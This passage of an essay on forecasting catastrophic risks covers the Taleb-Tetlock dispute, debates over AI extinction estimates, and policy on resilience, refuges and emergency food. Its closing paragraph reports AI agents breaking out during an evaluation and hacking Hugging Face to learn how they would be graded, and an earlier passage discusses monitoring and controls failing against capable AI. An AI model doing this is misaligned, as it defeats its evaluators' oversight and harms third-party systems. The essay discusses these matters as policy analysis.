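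This calculation assumes that superforecasters keep their advantage on threats with a 1% chance of being real. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody had tested this assumption and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the advantage to shrink towards zero as events become rarer. The scoring calculations for forecasters F and G suggest why the assumption would be hard to test.

Tetlock and colleagues' strongest argument is about precaution. Taleb and his co-authors had accepted that some warnings are frivolous and had limited their advice to systemic risks from processes that multiply, such as contagion. Tetlock and colleagues asked how anyone could recognise a frivolous warning without judging how likely it was to be true. Without that judgment, anyone with a frightening enough story could stop any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. The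 2023 reply argued that the language of false positives suits medicine but not insurance, where what matters is the distribution of losses. This did not answer the question, because an insurer still has to decide which distributions apply to real dangers.

Taleb and colleagues asked in return whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. It probably wouldn't, and it would not change the choice of programme in the worked example. Tetlock and colleagues gave the example of a president who learned in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. A change that large would have justified ordering masks and tests at once.

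Each argument suits a different kind of decision. Taleb is right that a government deciding how large a stockpile to buy, or how much capital a bank should hold, needs to know more than the chance of crossing a threshold. A yes-or-no forecast is more useful for deciding when to act, such as whether to evacuate an embassy this month, because the response is much the same whatever the final toll.

Human extinction is an exception to Taleb's objection. Its death toll is fixed because it would kill everyone, so its probability is enough to calculate the expected number of deaths. However, nobody can show that a forecast of that probability is right.

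By the end of the exchange, Taleb and Tetlock disagreed about whether the paper they wrote together in 2013 had called their approaches complementary. Tetlock's side challenged Taleb's side to publish the results of its investments that hedge against extreme events. Taleb's side replied that a single track record proves nothing and asked why superforecasters weren't rich.

### The argument against AI risk estimates

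The same dispute has become practical in AI policy, where governments are deciding whether to restrict AI to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability, none of which works for extinction caused by AI.

An inductive estimate counts similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons people have proposed for AI, such as extinct animal species or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model of the causes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate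 how much dust a large one would throw up. Attempts to do the same for AI start from guesses, for example about how many computations the human brain performs.

Forecasters are left with subjective judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists gave estimates from 0.25% to 12% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same kind of speculation as ordinary people's. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers.

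Their objection is partly political. They say a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a government that bans the release of an AI model has to be able to explain its reasons. They accept that companies and researchers may use such forecasts as they like. They also support forecasting smaller milestones in AI, because people can check those forecasts.

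They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected under the essay that this is itself a confident forecast about an unprecedented event. The objection is fair, and Tetlock and colleagues made the same point about Taleb.

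### The defence of numbers

Defenders of these estimates reply that everyone in the debate is already making forecasts, and that using words instead of numbers hides their disagreements. "Negligible" might mean one in a hundred to one person and one in a billion to another. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to such phrases, and their answers varied widely.

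Numbers also let people say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose Ann puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and Ben puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. Ben gives such an attack an 80% chance and would raise his estimate of extinction only to 10.2% if it happened. Ann gives it a 1% chance and would raise hers to one in a thousand. If the attack came, we would learn something about whose view of AI was more accurate.

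Ann's estimates are also inconsistent. If she gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one in a thousand chance if the attack happens, that route alone contributes $0.01 \times 0.001$, or one in 100,000. Her overall estimate can't be one in a million, which is ten times lower. Nobody could have found this inconsistency if she had said only that extinction was very unlikely. This is a good argument for writing probabilities down, but it doesn't show that the corrected figure is accurate enough to justify a law.

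The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to start improving itself and so become far more capable within 2 to 10 years, disputes a different part of the case in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example was the asteroid 2024 YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements settled the question. They did not regard nuclear war as speculative, because no amount of measurement would reveal whether one will happen.

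The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war and AI differ only in degree. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once disagreed tenfold about a person's annual risk of dying in a nuclear war. Future discoveries, such as learning what China's president intends to do about Taiwan, could also settle much of the uncertainty about war. The distinction doesn't tell a government what to do while it waits for an answer. Astronomers, for example, did not ignore the asteroid YR4 even though its true chance of impact might have been zero.

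The AI Futures Project's main example is COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the rapid spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the growthers relied on unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, and the group concludes that people who are deeply uncertain whether something is dangerous should not act as though they were certain it is safe.

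That principle is sound, but COVID-19 is one case, chosen after the fact. The group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet as a warning that did not come true. Someone would have to count both kinds of case to know how often warnings based on unproven assumptions come true. Even then, the principle would give a government a reason to do something about AI, but no way to decide how much to spend or whether to restrict the technology.

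### Resilience to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor made their case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. Their main alternative to resilience is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They consider this brittle, since one leaked model or one cheaper training method could defeat it. They sort the measures they recommend into four groups:

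| Group | Examples | If AI becomes hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Still useful |
| Direct defences | Early warning, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading access and authority | Competition, openly released models, several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

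They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, which a government could adopt without settling the argument about superintelligence. These policies still cost money, so the government would have to compare them with other ways to spend it. But nobody in the dispute expects them to do much harm, so an unreliable forecast is good enough for deciding whether to adopt them.

The fourth group of policies does require a forecast. Suppose that spreading access to AI saves $6 billion a year by helping people defend themselves against ordinary attacks, but raises the annual chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. The policy does more harm than good if that increase exceeds 0.006 percentage points. No forecaster can measure a change that small. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course,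 and they admit that such policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Their recommendation therefore depends on their view that this outcome is unlikely.

The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in May 2026, they replied that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The public can obtain models that trail the best ones by only a few months. For biological weapons, they want governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

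Narayanan and Kapoor draw their main precedent from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders adopted the tools too, and had an advantage because they could examine their own systems more closely. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also explain that governments neglect resilience because it needs money, legislation and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order.

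Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) provided some evidence for their view in November 2026. Attackers had begun using software designed to test an organisation's defences, which directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but found that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The centre wrote that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following established good practice. An organisation that installs updates promptly and protects its passwords doesn't need to predict which group will attack it or with which AI model.

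This is good evidence about the attacks that defenders noticed. The AI tools were easy to detect, and the centre warned that future ones might not be. Martin also reports that one of the centre's technical chiefs, David Chismon, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A week later the centre published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The finding about November's attacks may not hold for attackers who have such models.

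The centre still makes forecasts. In the same month, it warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and called for urgent investment in resilience because of this threat (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

Resilience depends on forecasts when the threat is still developing, as AI policy writer Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The first model able to help a novice attack a power grid will be expensive to build, but the cost of matching it will fall quickly. Toner calls the time between the first such model and the point when such models are widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

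If the buffer lasts six months and a country's hospitals need two years to replace their vulnerable software, the hospitals must start 18 months before the first dangerous model exists. They will do so only if someone forecasts that model. To lengthen the buffer, Toner recommends that companies delay the open release of new capabilities and that researchers get better at forecasting specific capabilities, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. These forecasts are much easier to check than a probability of extinction, because they can be compared with the trial's result.

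Resilience can also help a country compete with others. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) assumes that accidents and misuse will become a normal cost of using AI, and argues that a country should maximise what is left after those losses. For example, one country might gain $100 billion a year from advanced AI but lose 40% of it to such incidents. If another country starts two years later with the same annual gains but loses only 10%, its total net gains catch up six years after the first country began. Jackson treats resilience as a hedge that becomes more valuable as incidents become more severe and spread more easily. But he concentrates on futures between abundance and extinction, where a country can absorb its losses and carry on.

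Kapoor and Narayanan now favour a broad portfolio of defences. Their 2026 paper with Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, includes alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) in that portfolio, and says that resilience, the most neglected part, "must become central". The AI Futures Project also wants several defences. It thinks monitoring and restricting AI systems is valuable while they are close to human ability, mainly because this gains time, but expects such controls to fail against much more capable systems. It compares them to ordinary security measures, which stop common criminals but not a determined national intelligence service. The two sides therefore agree on much of what governments should do soon, but disagree about whether it would still work later.

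### When nobody can recover

Resilience usually means recovering from a shock, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Even Wildavsky, who preferred resilience to anticipation, made an exception for disasters that leave nobody to learn from them. For such threats, resilience can only mean ensuring that some people survive and have enough to eat.

One way to build resilience is to protect a group of people from the danger altogether. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations by how well they could serve as refuges in an extreme pandemic, and put Australia, New Zealand and Iceland at the top. All three later did well against COVID-19, though it was far milder than a disease able to kill everyone. An island refuge would also need to produce its own food and medicines and keep its machines running without imports, perhaps for years.

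A refuge changes the chance of extinction much more than it changes the expected number of deaths. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance this century of a disease that would otherwise kill everyone, and an island of five million people has a 50% chance of keeping it out. The refuge halves the chance of extinction, to 1 in 2,000. But even if it worked, more than 99.9% of the world's people would die. The case for building one therefore depends almost entirely on how much future generations matter, and people disagree widely about that.

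Emergency food could save far more of the people alive today. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The world's grain stocks would last only a few months. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have studied foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) simulated seaweed farms in tropical seas after a nuclear war and found that within 9 to 14 months the farms could supply the equivalent of about 45% of the world's food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and biofuel as well as for food.

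These foods would be just as useful after a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, so planners don't need to know which of the three will happen. But nobody has tried to produce them at close to the necessary scale, and the estimates assume that ships, factories and trade would still function after the war. Pilot farms and written plans would be cheap compared with storing years of grain, and they would show which assumptions fail.

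Refuges and emergency food would offer little protection from a hostile AI system more capable than people. Unlike a virus, such a system could search for the islands it missed. Toner, who supports adaptation as the main defence against people misusing AI, is much less confident that it would work against AI systems themselves, because people have no experience of machines more capable than they are. The remaining option is prevention, which requires a government to decide which threats to spend money on preventing.

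The 2022 tournament's estimates show how much a government's priorities can depend on the forecast. With eight billion people and 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction caused by AI means an average of about 390,000 expected deaths a year. The specialists' 3% gives about 3.1 million. Both far exceed the tens of thousands of deaths from natural disasters in a typical year. But if the superforecasters' estimate fell a thousandfold when they answered in the form "1 in X", a much smaller drop than the college graduates', the figure would be about 400 deaths a year. Preventing an AI catastrophe would be among a government's most urgent tasks on either of the first two estimates, but fire safety would probably deserve more money on the third.

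Counting possible future people does not resolve this. If extinction destroys trillions of possible lives, it outweighs every other danger at almost any probability, so the conclusion is the same whatever the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The comparison is a fair criticism of anyone who would accept unlimited sacrifices for a tiny reduction in risk, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

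Nobody can say how much prevention would achieve, either. The worked example assumed a measure that cuts the loss from one threat by 90%. For nuclear war and engineered diseases, governments have measures with known effects, such as reducing warheads or screening DNA orders. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting development would make the danger worse, while other researchers consider restrictions essential. A government that follows the wrong advice could spend heavily and increase the risk.

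Forecasters can be more useful in predicting the events that would come before such a catastrophe. Tetlock and colleagues suggest forecasting early-warning indicators because some of them happen often enough for the forecasts to be scored. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation would grade them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) propose a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and people concerned with AI safety, who mostly see this and similar incidents as a crisis for alignment. A government could ask forecasters how many such incidents to expect next year, how many agents they will involve and how long they will take to notice, and then check the answers.
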